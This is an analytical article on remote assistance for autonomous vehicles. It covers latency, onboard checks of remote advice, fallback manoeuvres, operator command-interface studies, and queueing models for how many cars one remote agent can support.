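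The senator's office cited 2019 research by Stefan Neumeier and others suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo said it had never used remote driving because remote driving is sensitive to latency. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a much shorter delay in a demonstration in Hungary, where a remote driver controlled a car from about 150 km away over 5G. The round-trip transmission took about 30 ms, and software and actuators brought the total to about 120 ms, which the researchers considered satisfactory at common urban speeds. The network accounted for only a quarter of that total, so a company that quotes transmission time alone may leave out most of the delay a remote driver would experience.

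Advice can stay valid for much longer than a steering command. If the agent replies that the van's driver is unloading furniture, that will probably remain true for several minutes, so a delay of eight seconds hardly reduces the answer's value. But "the oncoming lane is clear" may be false within two seconds. A sensible design therefore relies on the agent to explain why the van has stopped and on the ADS to check the oncoming lane, which it can do as it pulls out.

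The senator's office noted that no research or federal standard has identified the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. A single threshold would be hard to set because the risk depends on both how long an answer takes to arrive and how long it stays correct. A separate limit for each type of question would make more sense. May Mobility's controls prevent a vehicle from executing expired commands, which is one way to enforce such a limit, but the company did not publish how soon a command expires.

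The office also argued that May Mobility's worst-case delay of 500 ms might be too slow for useful guidance in a dangerous situation. That would be a strong objection if agents were supposed to prevent collisions, but when a danger leaves only half a second to act, there is no time for remote advice, however good the connection.

A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how little time there can be for remote help. According to a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old ran into the road between stopped cars. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. At that speed, the car would have covered 2.3 metres during Waymo's typical US round-trip delay, and another 7.6 metres if a remote agent had taken one second to react.

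A Waymo agent in Michigan became involved after the impact, called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. Waymo designs its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not a human confirms it, but this car first stopped in its travel lane. It is unclear from the NTSB account whether the car would have moved to the kerb without directions.

### Checking the answer

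When the reply reaches the vehicle, the ADS compares it with what the sensors currently detect. May Mobility's ADS has to validate and approve every suggestion, and can reject, adjust or delay it. Motional's repeats its assessment at the moment of execution and won't proceed if it detects an object in the planned path. Nuro designed its system to override inputs that could create a safety risk. Zoox's ADS determines whether and how to follow the guidance. The company told the senator that a car would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality, even if the tactician had been watching stale video.

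Waymo published an example in which the check worked. An agent suggested a route, but the ADS had detected a cyclist about to enter it, so the car waited. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to create space. The agent then proposed that the car rejoin the road, and it did.

The agent didn't need to predict where the cyclist would be several seconds later. The suggested route was still useful after the cyclist had passed, and the ADS chose when to take it. If a remote driver had been controlling the car, avoiding the cyclist would have depended on delayed images and delayed commands, unless the car had its own collision protection.

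The check can also cover traffic rules, though companies seem to set different limits. In 2023, Motional's cars refused any suggested manoeuvre that broke driving rules, including mounting a kerb or cutting across a parking lot. Researchers have proposed letting a human approve only these exceptions when a car is stuck, and in Waymo's driveway example an agent helps a car go beyond its usual limits. A strict rule check protects against a careless agent, but if a Motional car can only get past a fallen branch by crossing a solid line, it may have to wait until the road clears or someone comes to move the car.

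An onboard check works only where the vehicle has its own evidence. If an agent draws a path through a parked van, the sensors detect the van and the ADS rejects the path. But if the vehicle requests help because its software can't tell whether a row of cones closes the left lane, the ADS has little evidence to help it detect a wrong answer.

Some arithmetic makes this clearer. Suppose the ADS estimates a 60% chance that the cones close the lane, and agents answer this type of question correctly 98% of the time. The agent replies that the lane is open. The chance that it is really closed is now

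$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.02}{0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.4 \times 0.98} \approx 0.03$$

An ADS that weighs the answer properly will use the lane. If it had started out 99.9% sure that the lane was closed, the same reply would have left a 95% chance of closure, and the ADS could have refused. So an ADS can reject wrong answers mostly when it hardly needed to ask. Waymo's ADS asks some questions of this kind, because it sends requests even when it could confidently proceed, but it is least able to reject a wrong answer when it truly depends on the agent.

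The risk from the remaining 3% depends on the question. If the answer is wrong about a coned-off lane, the sensors may still detect a barrier or a worker in time to stop. The same chance of error is much harder to accept when the question is whether traffic must stop for children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after an agent wrongly answered that it was not a bus with active signals.

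An agent who corrects the vehicle's perception directly, for example by marking an area as free space, also changes the map that the ADS would otherwise use to reject a dangerous path. A safer design would keep the sensors' original measurements and compare them with the agent's mark, especially if something new enters the area.

Waymo told the senator that it tests in every software release cycle whether the system works as designed, including whether it refuses unsafe path suggestions. This is better evidence than an assurance alone, but it concerns paths, which are the easier part to check. None of the seven letters included the number of suggestions that vehicles had refused or the number of wrong answers they had followed. Without both figures, outsiders can't tell how often the check catches a mistake.

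### When no answer comes

A vehicle may get no answer because the connection has failed, every suitable agent is busy, or the agent doesn't respond. Aurora has a safety requirement that covers all three cases. Interiano told the senator that the truck's safety should not suffer if a specialist fails to respond for any reason. The truck would instead carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

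To meet this requirement, the truck must send its request while it still has a safe option. At 65 mph, it travels 29 metres per second. Aurora's long-range laser sensor can detect objects more than 450 metres away. If the truck recognised a road closure at 450 metres and needed 200 metres to stop gently, a specialist would have less than nine seconds to answer before the truck had to brake. Recognising a closure usually takes longer than detecting an object, so the truck may need to slow down as soon as it sends the request.

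Waymo, Zoox, Nuro and Motional described similar fallbacks, mostly for a lost connection. Waymo instructs agents to escalate when delays become significant, and its cars look for a safe place to pull over if they can't maintain a stable connection. If an operations centre goes down, Waymo's system reassigns its work to another centre. Zoox's cars can pull over without any connection to a tactician, and Nuro programs its vehicles to reach a safe state if they lose connectivity completely.

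Motional's cars carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the connection drops during an interaction. By the company's description, the car may move to a safe position before it stops. If the taxi loses its connection halfway round the delivery van, for example, it is in the oncoming lane and should finish the pass before stopping. Motional can also ground vehicles when poor connectivity might affect safe operation or oversight.

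A vehicle may be able to drive safely alone and still pull over when it loses contact, because nobody could help if it later got stuck or had an emergency on board. These fallbacks therefore aren't necessarily a concession that the vehicles rely on remote humans, though the senator's office saw them as one. Motional described its policy as a precaution that also keeps the company aware of what its fleet is doing.

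The office's stronger point was that the fallback assumes the vehicle can get off the road without guidance. A car may have requested help precisely because a sensor is blocked or because it cannot find a permitted way forward. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) raises a related problem with SAE's definition of remote assistance, which applies to situations an ADS cannot manage. The paper argues that such situations could lead to unreasonable risk.

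Aurora's requirement is reasonable when the vehicle can wait safely for an answer. A taxi that can't decide how to pass a van, for example, can wait behind it. But a taxi that can't tell whether it has stopped on a railway crossing has no safe way to wait, and a late answer could be fatal. The vehicle must then be able to get out of danger on its own, or its operator has to keep it away from such places.

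Even a safe stop can cause trouble for other people. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that stopped driverless vehicles take first responders' time and resources away from more urgent work, and suggests that remote help could reduce this burden. A stopped vehicle may also need a person's approval to move again. An Aurora truck that has stopped because of a fault may return to its route only after the fault is resolved and a specialist clears it. If the connection has failed completely, somebody has to travel to the truck.

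## Designing commands that operators can use

A remote agent can send only what the interface offers. If the interface is a list of commands, its designers have to decide in advance which commands to include, what each one makes the vehicle do, and which to show for a given request. A missing command leaves the vehicle stuck, and a vague one makes the agent guess what the vehicle will do. To work on this problem, Felix Tener and Joel Lanir of the University of Haifa asked experts where vehicles get stuck, asked experienced operators which commands they would use, and then tested the commands on a screen.

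### From situations to commands

For *Toward the Design of a Tele-assistance User Interface for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tener and Lanir (2023) interviewed 14 experts from car companies, start-ups and universities, who had about 20 years of experience on average. They sorted the answers into eight kinds of situation. Obstacles on the road came up most (40 mentions), followed by infrastructure such as broken traffic lights or roads that no longer match the map (35), technical faults (32) and bad weather (22). The others were dealing with people (19), damaged or altered road surfaces (16), complex traffic, mostly joining a busy road (15), and rules that the vehicle would have to break (11).

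These counts reflect the situations the experts thought of, which may differ from those vehicles meet most often. Some of the situations, such as a flat tyre, need more than a driving command. The design team's first list of almost 40 commands therefore included "call a tow truck" and "recalibrate sensors" as well as "bypass from left / right" and "ignore this sign".

The team had brainstormed that list itself. For *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Tener and Lanir asked 17 people which high-level commands they would use in ten situations, nine shown as simulated clips and one described to them. All 17 had operated unmanned ground vehicles or helped develop systems for operating them, and seven had gained most of their experience in the army. The researchers merged synonyms such as "continue" and "go ahead" and sorted the results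 into six groups. The totals below add up the published counts for each command.

| Group | Examples | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Contact the passenger or the police, honk, switch on hazard lights | 206 |
| Route | Reroute, pull over, bypass, plot a path | 167 |
| Pace | Continue, progress slowly, wait, set speed | 104 |
| Driving modes and routines | Take manual control, cautious mode, flat-tyre routine | 89 |
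| Camera view | Zoom, switch cameras | 20 |
| Lane position | Keep to the far right, follow the orange lines | 17 |

The most common single command was "take manual control", with 72 mentions, although the exercise was meant to find ways of avoiding manual control. "Continue" was second, with 51. Tener and Lanir concluded that remote driving will remain necessary as a fallback. Habit may account for some of the 72 mentions, because the researchers noticed in their next study that operators tended to prefer the systems they already knew.

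About a third of all mentions concerned talking or signalling to other people. Operators wanted to ask a sick passenger what was wrong, or to hear a police officer at a road block. One disliked telephoning anybody and preferred a button that reports a hazard automatically. In *You, Me, and the AV*, Tener, Lanir and Boker propose research into some options for reaching people near the car: a live video link on the windscreen, a typed message on the bodywork, or a planned route projected onto the road. The right choice probably depends on whether the other person is an officer, a cyclist or a driver whose car is blocked in.

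Some suggestions would change how the vehicle behaves for longer than one manoeuvre. Operators proposed a "cautious" mode for a street with unfamiliar paving, an "off-road" mode for getting round a fallen tree, and an "aggressive" mode for joining heavy traffic. One operator suggested a single emergency command for a flat tyre, which would make the vehicle switch on its hazard lights, warn people nearby and pull over. Another wanted to mark an obstacle on a map and tell other vehicles to avoid that road. That suggestion is close to a standing instruction, even though the researchers had shown the operators one vehicle in one situation at a time.

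Seven of the 17 operators later reviewed draft screens for three of the situations and rejected several commands that the group had suggested. Five objected to "continue" as an option when a tree blocks the road. Two doubted "gap keep", which makes the car follow a chosen vehicle at a set distance, because in heavy traffic that vehicle might be gone before the operator had selected it. A command that sounds sensible in an interview can be useless in a particular situation, so commands need testing in each situation.

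### Testing the commands on a screen

In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) built the commands into a tablet prototype with 175 linked screens. It covered three situations: police blocking the road, joining heavy traffic, and a static obstacle such as a fallen tree. The tablet shows what has stopped the vehicle and offers a short list of suitable commands, with the full list under a second tab. Choosing a command opens a brief dialogue. "Reroute", for example, leads to "find alternative route", "confirm" and "cancel". The operator can also plot a path, pick a route that the software proposes, label an object, or switch to a steering wheel and pedals.

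The short list is useful only if the vehicle correctly identifies why it has stopped, which Tener and Lanir assume it usually will. If the vehicle misclassified a shadow as an obstacle, the tablet would show several ways round the shadow. The operator would have to realise nothing was there and look for "continue" under the other tab.

Fourteen people tried the prototype in video calls that lasted 90 minutes on average. Twelve had extensive experience operating ground vehicles remotely, and two had developed systems for it. They discussed the screens, resolved each situation with several different commands, and filled in two questionnaires.

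Thirteen of the 14 participants thought that guiding a vehicle with discrete commands was realistic and desirable. The other thought it possible only on roads where every vehicle drives itself. Four of the 13 said it depends on the situation, and one of them estimated that commands would work in 7 cases out of 10, with manual driving needed for the other three.

That estimate is one person's guess. Of the seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey, only Tesla lets its staff drive remotely. If the estimate is right, three in ten requests at the other six would leave a vehicle waiting until the road cleared or somebody arrived to move it. The share is probably lower for a fleet whose software already copes with heavy traffic, one of the three test situations.

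The usability questionnaire uses a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Its benchmark comes from 21 earlier studies of other systems.

| Scale | Prototype | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| Usefulness of the system | 2.36 | 2.80 |
| Quality of information | 3.46 | 3.02 |
| Quality of interface | 2.71 | 2.49 |

Tener and Lanir describe these scores as good, though "average" would be fairer. The prototype scored better than the benchmark on usefulness and worse on information and interface quality, but with only 14 people, even the largest of these gaps could be due to chance. The operators were fairly positive about the prototype but hardly enthusiastic, giving it 0.89 for usefulness and 1.05 for satisfaction on an acceptance questionnaire that runs from −2 to 2.

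The prototype also left out most of what makes the job hard. Operators clicked through prepared images, could press only the spots the designers had made active, and couldn't judge how fast other vehicles were moving. They had almost no way to make a mistake and recover from it. A test like this can show whether people understand a command, but not whether they would give it at the right moment.

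The 2025 results aren't fully independent of the 2024 ones either. Several remarks appear almost word for word in both papers, so some of the same people probably took part in both studies, and their approval of commands shouldn't count twice.

### Driving with buttons

The main design problem was the command "progress slowly". One operator distinguished between commands that hand a decision to the ADS and commands that act at once. With "bypass from left", the ADS works out the path and timing of the whole manoeuvre. "Progress slowly" makes the car move immediately, and at a busy junction the operator may have to press it, watch the car edge out, and press it again.

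Five operators wanted this command refined, and one asked whether the car would slide forward and stop or move a fixed distance. In the 2024 study, one operator had suggested that the car move half a metre and then stop. Another idea was for the car to roll while the operator held the button down.

If the car has to edge out five metres to join the traffic and moves half a metre per press, the operator has to press the button ten times and check the traffic before each press. Suppose the video arrives 150 milliseconds late, the operator takes a second to look and press, and the command takes another 150 milliseconds to reach the car. The car then moves 1.3 seconds after the scene that prompted the press, and in that time an approaching car at 30 mph covers about 17 metres. Like a remote driver, the operator has to time the car's movements against live traffic using delayed video, but with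 a cruder control. If the operator could hold the button down to keep the car moving, it would work like an accelerator pedal.

One operator said the point was not to "drive in real-time with buttons". *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* points out that the equipment an operator uses does not determine whether they are driving. A person who taps "progress slowly" is assisting the ADS if it still judges the gap and will not move into the path of a motorcycle, but they are driving the car with a tablet if it moves whenever they tap.

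A better command would specify when it ends, such as "edge forward until you can see past the parked lorry, join when there is a gap, and ask again after 30 seconds". The human permits the car to edge out, and the ADS times the movement. The "aggressive" mode that two operators proposed is a rougher version of the same idea, since it would presumably let the car accept smaller gaps.

However, such a command works only if the ADS can judge gaps. If it can, the human is mostly giving permission. Otherwise, rewording the command won't help, and somebody has to drive or the car has to take another route. This may be why operators most wanted a steering wheel in heavy traffic. Five of the seven reviewers in 2024 preferred manual control there, as did four of the 14 operators in 2025. One of them wanted to be able to swerve if a motorcycle entered the junction.

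Commands that take effect immediately still suit a stopped car that needs to move a very short distance. Tesla's short nudges and Waymo's 2 mph tool for leaving a traffic lane are examples. These are easier to justify than commands to inch across a junction because the car needs only a few small movements at walking pace or less and doesn't have to find a gap in crossing traffic.

### Arriving without context

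At a road block, a remote agent sees a stopped vehicle and a police car, but has not seen the warning signs and queue of cars that a driver would have seen on the way there. To choose a command, the agent has to build up what psychologists call situation awareness. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha et al., 2023) uses Mica Endsley's three-level account of it. The agent first perceives what is there, such as an officer with a raised hand. The agent then works out what it means, for example that the officer is stopping only this lane, and finally predicts what will happen next, perhaps that the officer will wave the car through in a minute.

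A camera link makes the first level harder. *The human-factors' challenges of (tele)drivers of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists limited awareness of the scene, an indirect sense of the vehicle's motion, and communication delay as problems for remote drivers but not for drivers in the car. An operator who sends commands can manage without feeling the car accelerate, but still needs to understand the scene.

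Tener and Lanir designed their tablet to give operators the context they missed before connecting to the car. A bar at the top shows the speed limit and road signs from the stretch the car has already driven. A red circle marks whatever stopped the car, and a line on the road shows where it will go next. One operator found the signs very useful because a remote person hasn't seen the road leading up to the scene. Others asked for a rear camera before a U-turn, a map that stays in view, and cameras they could point themselves. In the 2024 study, one operator wanted to zoom in on a police officer to read the officer's gestures.

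Adding all of this could make the operator's job harder. Three operators said the video takes so much attention that people may miss a warning at the edge of the screen. Tener and Lanir therefore recommend showing fewer items and placing them on top of the video, where the operator is already looking. Three operators also worried that the view from behind the car looked like a driving game and might make people careless.

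All 14 operators nevertheless found that view helpful. It shows the car from behind and above, and in a real system, software would assemble it from several sensors. One operator doubted this was possible, because laser sensors have a limited range and other objects block their beams. The same person had built something similar at work and reported that users stopped looking at the cameras. Tener and Lanir treat this as a sign of how useful the view is, but it is also worrying, because people who ignore the cameras are unlikely to notice what the car has missed.

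Tener and Lanir suggest that an operator should be able to overrule the vehicle when only a traffic rule or a shadow is holding it back, but not when there is a physical obstacle such as a wall or a deep puddle. In one situation that Schrank and colleagues tested, a vehicle stops at a puddle because buildings are reflected in it, and the operator's task is to clear the vehicle to drive on. Even with good cameras, a deep puddle and a shallow one can look the same on a screen. An operator who can't tell which it is should wait for another car to drive through first, or send the vehicle another way.

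### Time, workload and mistakes

Schrank and colleagues, most of them at the German Aerospace Center, built a workplace with seven screens and tested it in a simulation. Their 34 participants were aged 23 to 31 and had the engineering qualifications that German law requires of remote operators, whom it calls Technical Supervisors. Each participant cleared a vehicle to pass a puddle, set waypoints around a parked vehicle, and chose a new route around a closed road.

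They did these tasks with and without a second task, in which they heard a spoken digit every five seconds. They had to say whether each digit matched the previous one or, in the harder version, the one two places back. This second task stood in for competing demands on a real operator, such as a request from another vehicle. The table averages the results over the three driving tasks.

| Second task | Handling time | Workload (1 to 21) | Situation awareness (−5 to 13) |
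|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 s | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Match the previous digit | 40.6 s | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Match the digit two back | 47.4 s | 10.3 | 6.0 |

Participants took six to eight seconds on average to accept each request. The digits made no clear difference to that time, but they did affect how long people then took to resolve the request. Everyone did the driving tasks alone first, so practice probably hid some of the slowdown from adding a second task. Comparing the two digit tasks is fairer because their order varied from person to person. Handling time was 6.8 seconds, or 17%, longer with the harder digit task than with the easier one.

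Without the digits, clearing the vehicle at the puddle took 33 seconds, choosing a route 46 seconds and setting waypoints 51 seconds. Thirty-three seconds is slow for a task that amounts to saying "yes", especially as Waymo reports getting answers within "a matter of seconds". But these participants had only a short introduction to the workplace, and the length of the scenarios and the number of steps on the screen added to the times, so the differences between tasks are more informative than the totals.

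Participants gave the workplace a good usability score of 76 out of 100, and their workload stayed below the middle of the scale. However, the researchers timed the decisions without scoring whether they were right, and the awareness figures are participants' ratings of their own understanding. An agent who confidently misread a school bus could therefore do well on every measure in the table.

Schrank and colleagues also suggest having someone else talk to passengers, so that the person resolving a request can concentrate on it. That is hard to reconcile with the operators' 2024 wish list, in which communication commands were the largest group. A sick passenger may have to explain the problem before anybody can choose between pulling over and driving to a hospital. A colleague could take the call and pass on only the decision that affects the route.

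In a smaller German experiment, reported in Nick, Käppler and Deml's *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, 18 people responded to six filmed road scenes by labelling the obstacle, drawing a path or tapping waypoints. Labelling took 28 seconds on average, drawing 34 and tapping 36, but these differences could have been due to chance. The abstract reports no significant difference in workload either, but the detailed results show a significantly lower overall workload for labelling, at 5.0 on a 21-point scale, against 6.9 for drawing and 6.2 for waypoints. Labelling only required choosing between three buttons. Because the scenes were recordings, the experiment could not test whether a label would have been enough to get the car moving.

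Participants in that experiment liked waypoints least, whereas those in the study by Colley and colleagues rated waypoints as more usable than drawing. The first group drew with a pen on a touchscreen and the second with a mouse, which may explain the difference. If so, a company has to test forms of input on its own equipment instead of relying on a general ranking.

None of these experiments included a steering wheel, so they don't show whether commands are better than remote driving. Tener and Lanir expect commands to be quicker, safer and less tiring, but concede that the time saving is unproven, because the operator may have to watch the manoeuvre until it ends, as with a drawn trajectory. Commands save time only if the operator can trust the car and turn to something else.

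Their argument about safety is also indirect. They cite Waymo research that found 0.41 crashes per million miles for its cars and 2.78 for human drivers. Those figures cover driving in general, most of which the cars do without help, so they provide little evidence about the cases in which a car asks for help.

To compare commands with remote driving, Tener and Lanir planned an experiment in which inexperienced people would resolve the same situations both ways. The nearest measured comparison so far is the German test-track demonstration, in which one operator got a car through roadworks faster with a steering wheel than by clicking out a trajectory. Colley and colleagues mention another study, in which eight industry experts judged six forms of input. They favoured combining shared control with path choice and corrections to the car's perception, so the control room would still need a steering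 wheel.

No vehicles moved in Tener and Lanir's command studies, but research on remote driving has gone beyond simulators. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses data from remote-driving systems in real road environments, and *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) evaluates a bird's-eye view in the field with full-scale vehicles.

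## How many vehicles one person can help

A remote agent who takes 30 seconds over each request can answer 120 an hour if another request is always waiting. At that rate, one agent could cover about 120 cars if each makes one request an hour, but only about 30 if each makes four.

For a team of agents, the usual measure is utilisation, the share of their time on duty that requests take up:

$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{\text{vehicles} \times \text{request rate} \times \text{handling time}}{\text{agents}}$$

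The request rate is the number of requests a vehicle makes per hour of driving, so the handling time must also be in hours. If 100 cars each make one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, two agents sharing the work spend 50 of their combined 120 minutes on requests, so utilisation is about 42%.

A company can lower utilisation by adding agents, giving them a quicker interface or taking cars off the road. It can also lower the request rate, either through better software or through a standing instruction that answers a common question in advance. Halving the request rate lowers utilisation as much as doubling the number of agents.

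### Fan-out

Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, mention an older way of posing the problem. In the early 2000s, researchers studying human-robot teams used the word "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can effectively control. The usual formula is

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

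Fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus 1. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to set it going again. The 1 is the robot the person is currently helping. A car that drives for 15 minutes between requests and then needs 30 seconds of an agent's time has a fan-out of 15/0.5 + 1 = 31.

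This is the maximum, because it assumes that each of the 31 cars requests help just as the agent finishes with another. In practice, requests sometimes overlap and cars have to wait, and at other times no car needs help and the agent is idle.

The formula also fails if the person has to watch the vehicles, since a car that needs constant watching has almost no neglect time. According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12, largely because earlier studies mixed monitoring with giving help. In its experiment, 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated cars in a suburb modelled on Coventry and passed those that might need help to a separate operator.

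Remote operators monitored best with five to seven cars and could cope with nine for a while. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for help that the cars didn't need. A better display may reduce that problem. Bogg and Birrell (2026) found in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* that a visual alert cut unnecessary interventions.

A company whose agents only answer requests can therefore give each of them many more vehicles than a company whose agents watch the fleet.

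### When cars have to queue

A car that has stopped to wait for an agent makes no new requests, so requests arrive more slowly as the queue grows. Engineers have long modelled a few mechanics looking after many machines in the same way, since a broken machine can't break down again until somebody repairs it.

Suppose the 100 cars in the earlier example, served by two agents, stop whenever they ask for help. A storm brings down branches across the city, and the request rate rises from one to four per hour of driving. If all the cars kept driving, they would make 400 requests an hour, but two agents can answer only 240. Cars collect in the queue until 40 are standing still and the 60 still driving make just 240 requests an hour.

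The delay follows from Little's law, a general result about queues. The number of stopped cars equals the rate at which agents release them multiplied by the average time each one is stopped. With 40 cars stopped and agents releasing 240 an hour, each request takes about 10 minutes on average, and an agent works on it for 30 seconds of that time.

Suppose someone gives the fleet a standing instruction for passing fallen branches, and this removes about two-thirds of the requests. The rate falls to 1.3 requests per hour of driving, utilisation is about 54%, and the queue nearly disappears. The table shows this case and some others, assuming that requests arrive at random and handling times vary around an average of 30 seconds.

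| Requests per car per hour of driving | Utilisation from the formula | Cars driving | Cars standing | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 99 | 1 | 36 seconds |
| 1.3 | 54% | 98 to 99 | 1 to 2 | 41 seconds |
| 2 | 83% | 96 | 4 | 74 seconds |
| 3 | 125% | 80 | 20 | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 167% | 60 | 40 | 10 minutes |

A result above 100% means that the agents can't keep up unless some of the cars stop driving. The number of cars standing rises abruptly as requests increase. At two requests an hour, four cars are standing and the agents are still idle for about a fifth of their time. At three requests an hour, five times as many cars are standing.

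At four requests an hour, the fan-out is 31 cars per agent, or 62 for the two agents. Of these, 60 are driving and the agents are helping the other two. The remaining 38 cars add nothing to the fleet's throughput and may be blocking traffic.

Zoox told Senator Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its agents are in real time and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available, brings in more agents or transfers sessions to another centre. Reducing the fleet would help in the example. With 62 cars instead of 100, about 55 would be driving and seven standing, and a request would take just under two minutes. The company would have five fewer cars driving and 33 fewer standing in the street.

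Zoox would have to act early for this to work. A car that has stopped for help can't go back to the depot until someone responds, and a car with a passenger has to finish the trip. Refusing new bookings reduces the number of cars on the road only gradually.

A real queue could be worse than the modelled one. A stopped car can block another car from the same fleet, which then also requests help. Agents under pressure may also slow down. In the German workplace experiment by Schrank and colleagues, handling time was 17% longer when the competing task was harder. If a backlog had the same effect here, each request would take about 35 seconds, and 51 cars would be driving instead of 60.

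However, the problem is smaller than the model predicts for a fleet like Waymo's, because its cars send requests while still moving and many of those requests never cause a stop.

### Bunched requests and large teams

Utilisation is an average, so it doesn't reflect when requests arrive. If the 100 requests of a quiet hour arrive in ten groups of ten, the two agents are still busy 42% of the time, but the average wait for an agent is about a minute, compared with six seconds when requests arrive independently.

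Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how to staff a remote centre when work arrives in bunches. Their motivating case was look-ahead assistance. As a car approaches something uncertain, software simulates several ways the scene might develop and sends each version to a different person. The car then uses the answer that fits what happens. Simulating more futures, or giving the same one to several people, makes the help more reliable, but one car can then occupy a whole team at once.

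Their method therefore bases staffing on the probability that the work exceeds the team's capacity, rather than on average workload. They still concluded that a remote centre is substantially more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car.

Larger teams handle random bursts of requests with shorter waits. If agents were busy 80% of the time and each request took 30 seconds, a car would wait an average of two minutes for a lone agent, 53 seconds for a team of two, six seconds for a team of ten and well under a second for a team of 70. This explains a comment by Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. Vogt said that Cruise was deliberately overstaffed because its small fleet had to handle local bursts of requests, and that he expected a larger fleet to need fewer agents per car.

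Having a larger fleet doesn't help when one event, such as the San Francisco blackout, affects every car in a city, because a fleet ten times as large then makes ten times as many requests for help at once.

### Requests that can't wait

Hickert, Li and Wu modelled a job in which waiting is not an option. An automated car is about to join a motorway, and a remote supervisor has to take control if another vehicle could reach the merge point at the same time. If every supervisor is busy, the car merges unsupervised, which the model counts as a dangerous situation. The share of cars that go without a supervisor is

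$$P_k = \frac{a^k/k!}{\sum_{i=0}^{k} a^i/i!}$$

Here $k$ is the number of supervisors and $a$ is the average number of merges that need one at any moment. If $a$ is 8, a team of 8 would miss almost a quarter of the merges, a team of 16 fewer than one in 200, and a team of 25 fewer than one in a million. A company that needs the last of these rates has to employ about three times as many people as the average workload suggests, and most of them will be idle most of the time.

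Hickert and colleagues found that cooperation between cars helps far more than extra supervisors. In their model, a cooperating car on the motorway can slow down to open a gap for a merging car, which also holds back the human drivers behind it. The merging car then often needs no supervision. According to MIT News, when cooperating cars made up 30% of traffic, one supervisor for every 47 automated vehicles covered 99.9999% of merges. Without cooperation, coverage fell below 99%.

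*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) uses traffic reconstructed from sensor records instead of an idealised road. It simulates one weekday in August 2018 at 1,097 merge points in three Californian counties. The results for Los Angeles County show the largest number of supervisors needed at any moment, with the daily average in brackets.

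| Automated share of traffic | One supervisor per automated car | Risky merges only, no cooperation | Risky merges only, with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5,067 (2,653) | 32 (8.1) | 25 (7.0) |
| 50% | 10,181 (5,317) | 48 (16.2) | 36 (11.3) |
| 75% | 15,329 (7,953) | 67 (24.2) | 38 (12.0) |

Even on an ordinary weekday, the peak was about three or four times the average. One team for all three counties needed fewer people than three separate teams, and the difference grew as the required reliability rose.

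The weak point is the assumption that a supervisor can take over within five seconds. The evidence for it comes mostly from drivers sitting in the car. Hickert and colleagues also cite Cruise's statement that its agents answered 98% of sessions within three seconds, but answering a request for advice is much easier than taking control of a car at motorway speed. Mary Cummings and others considered it unsafe to expect remote staff to take control within seconds. So even if the model gives the right number of supervisors, they may not be able to do the job safely. The model also leaves out breaks and the time a supervisor needs between tasks.

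### What the published ratios reveal

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This is close to the merging model's ratio of one for every 47, but the similarity is a coincidence, because requests to Waymo's agents can usually wait a few seconds.

The number of agents on duty is also smaller than the number employed. Keeping 70 agents on duty day and night takes 11,760 hours of work a week. If each agent worked 40 hours a week, Waymo would need 294 of them, or about one for every ten vehicles, before allowing for holidays or illness.

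Waymo's fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an agent was on duty. Each mile therefore had at most 10.6 seconds of agent time behind it. With an assumed handling time and utilisation, this figure gives an estimate of how far a car travels between requests that an agent handles:

| Handling time | Agents busy 30% of the time | Agents busy 60% of the time | Agents busy all the time |
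|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.1 miles | 1.6 miles | 0.9 miles |
| 30 seconds | 9.4 miles | 4.7 miles | 2.8 miles |
| 60 seconds | 19 miles | 9.4 miles | 5.7 miles |

The last column shows the highest rate of requests that agents would have time to handle. If requests take 30 seconds on average, that is one every 2.8 miles. The actual rate could be much lower, because the agents could be idle for most of their shifts.

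The table's estimates of Waymo's request rate differ by a factor of 20, and Waymo has published neither of the two numbers needed to choose between them, so none of them can be treated as a measurement. The company told the senator that an interaction typically lasts "only seconds", which favours the top row, but its 70 agents include a team that deals with collisions, police officers and tow trucks. Those cases probably take much longer. The table also omits requests that the car settles before an agent answers. If cars settle four in five requests this way, they make five times as many requests as the agents handle.

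The ratio of 43 vehicles per agent also counts the whole fleet, including cars that are not in service. The fleet drives four million miles a week, which is only about eight miles per vehicle per hour averaged over day and night, so many cars must be parked or charging at any moment. If cars in service average 15 mph, about 1,600 are out at once, or 23 per agent.

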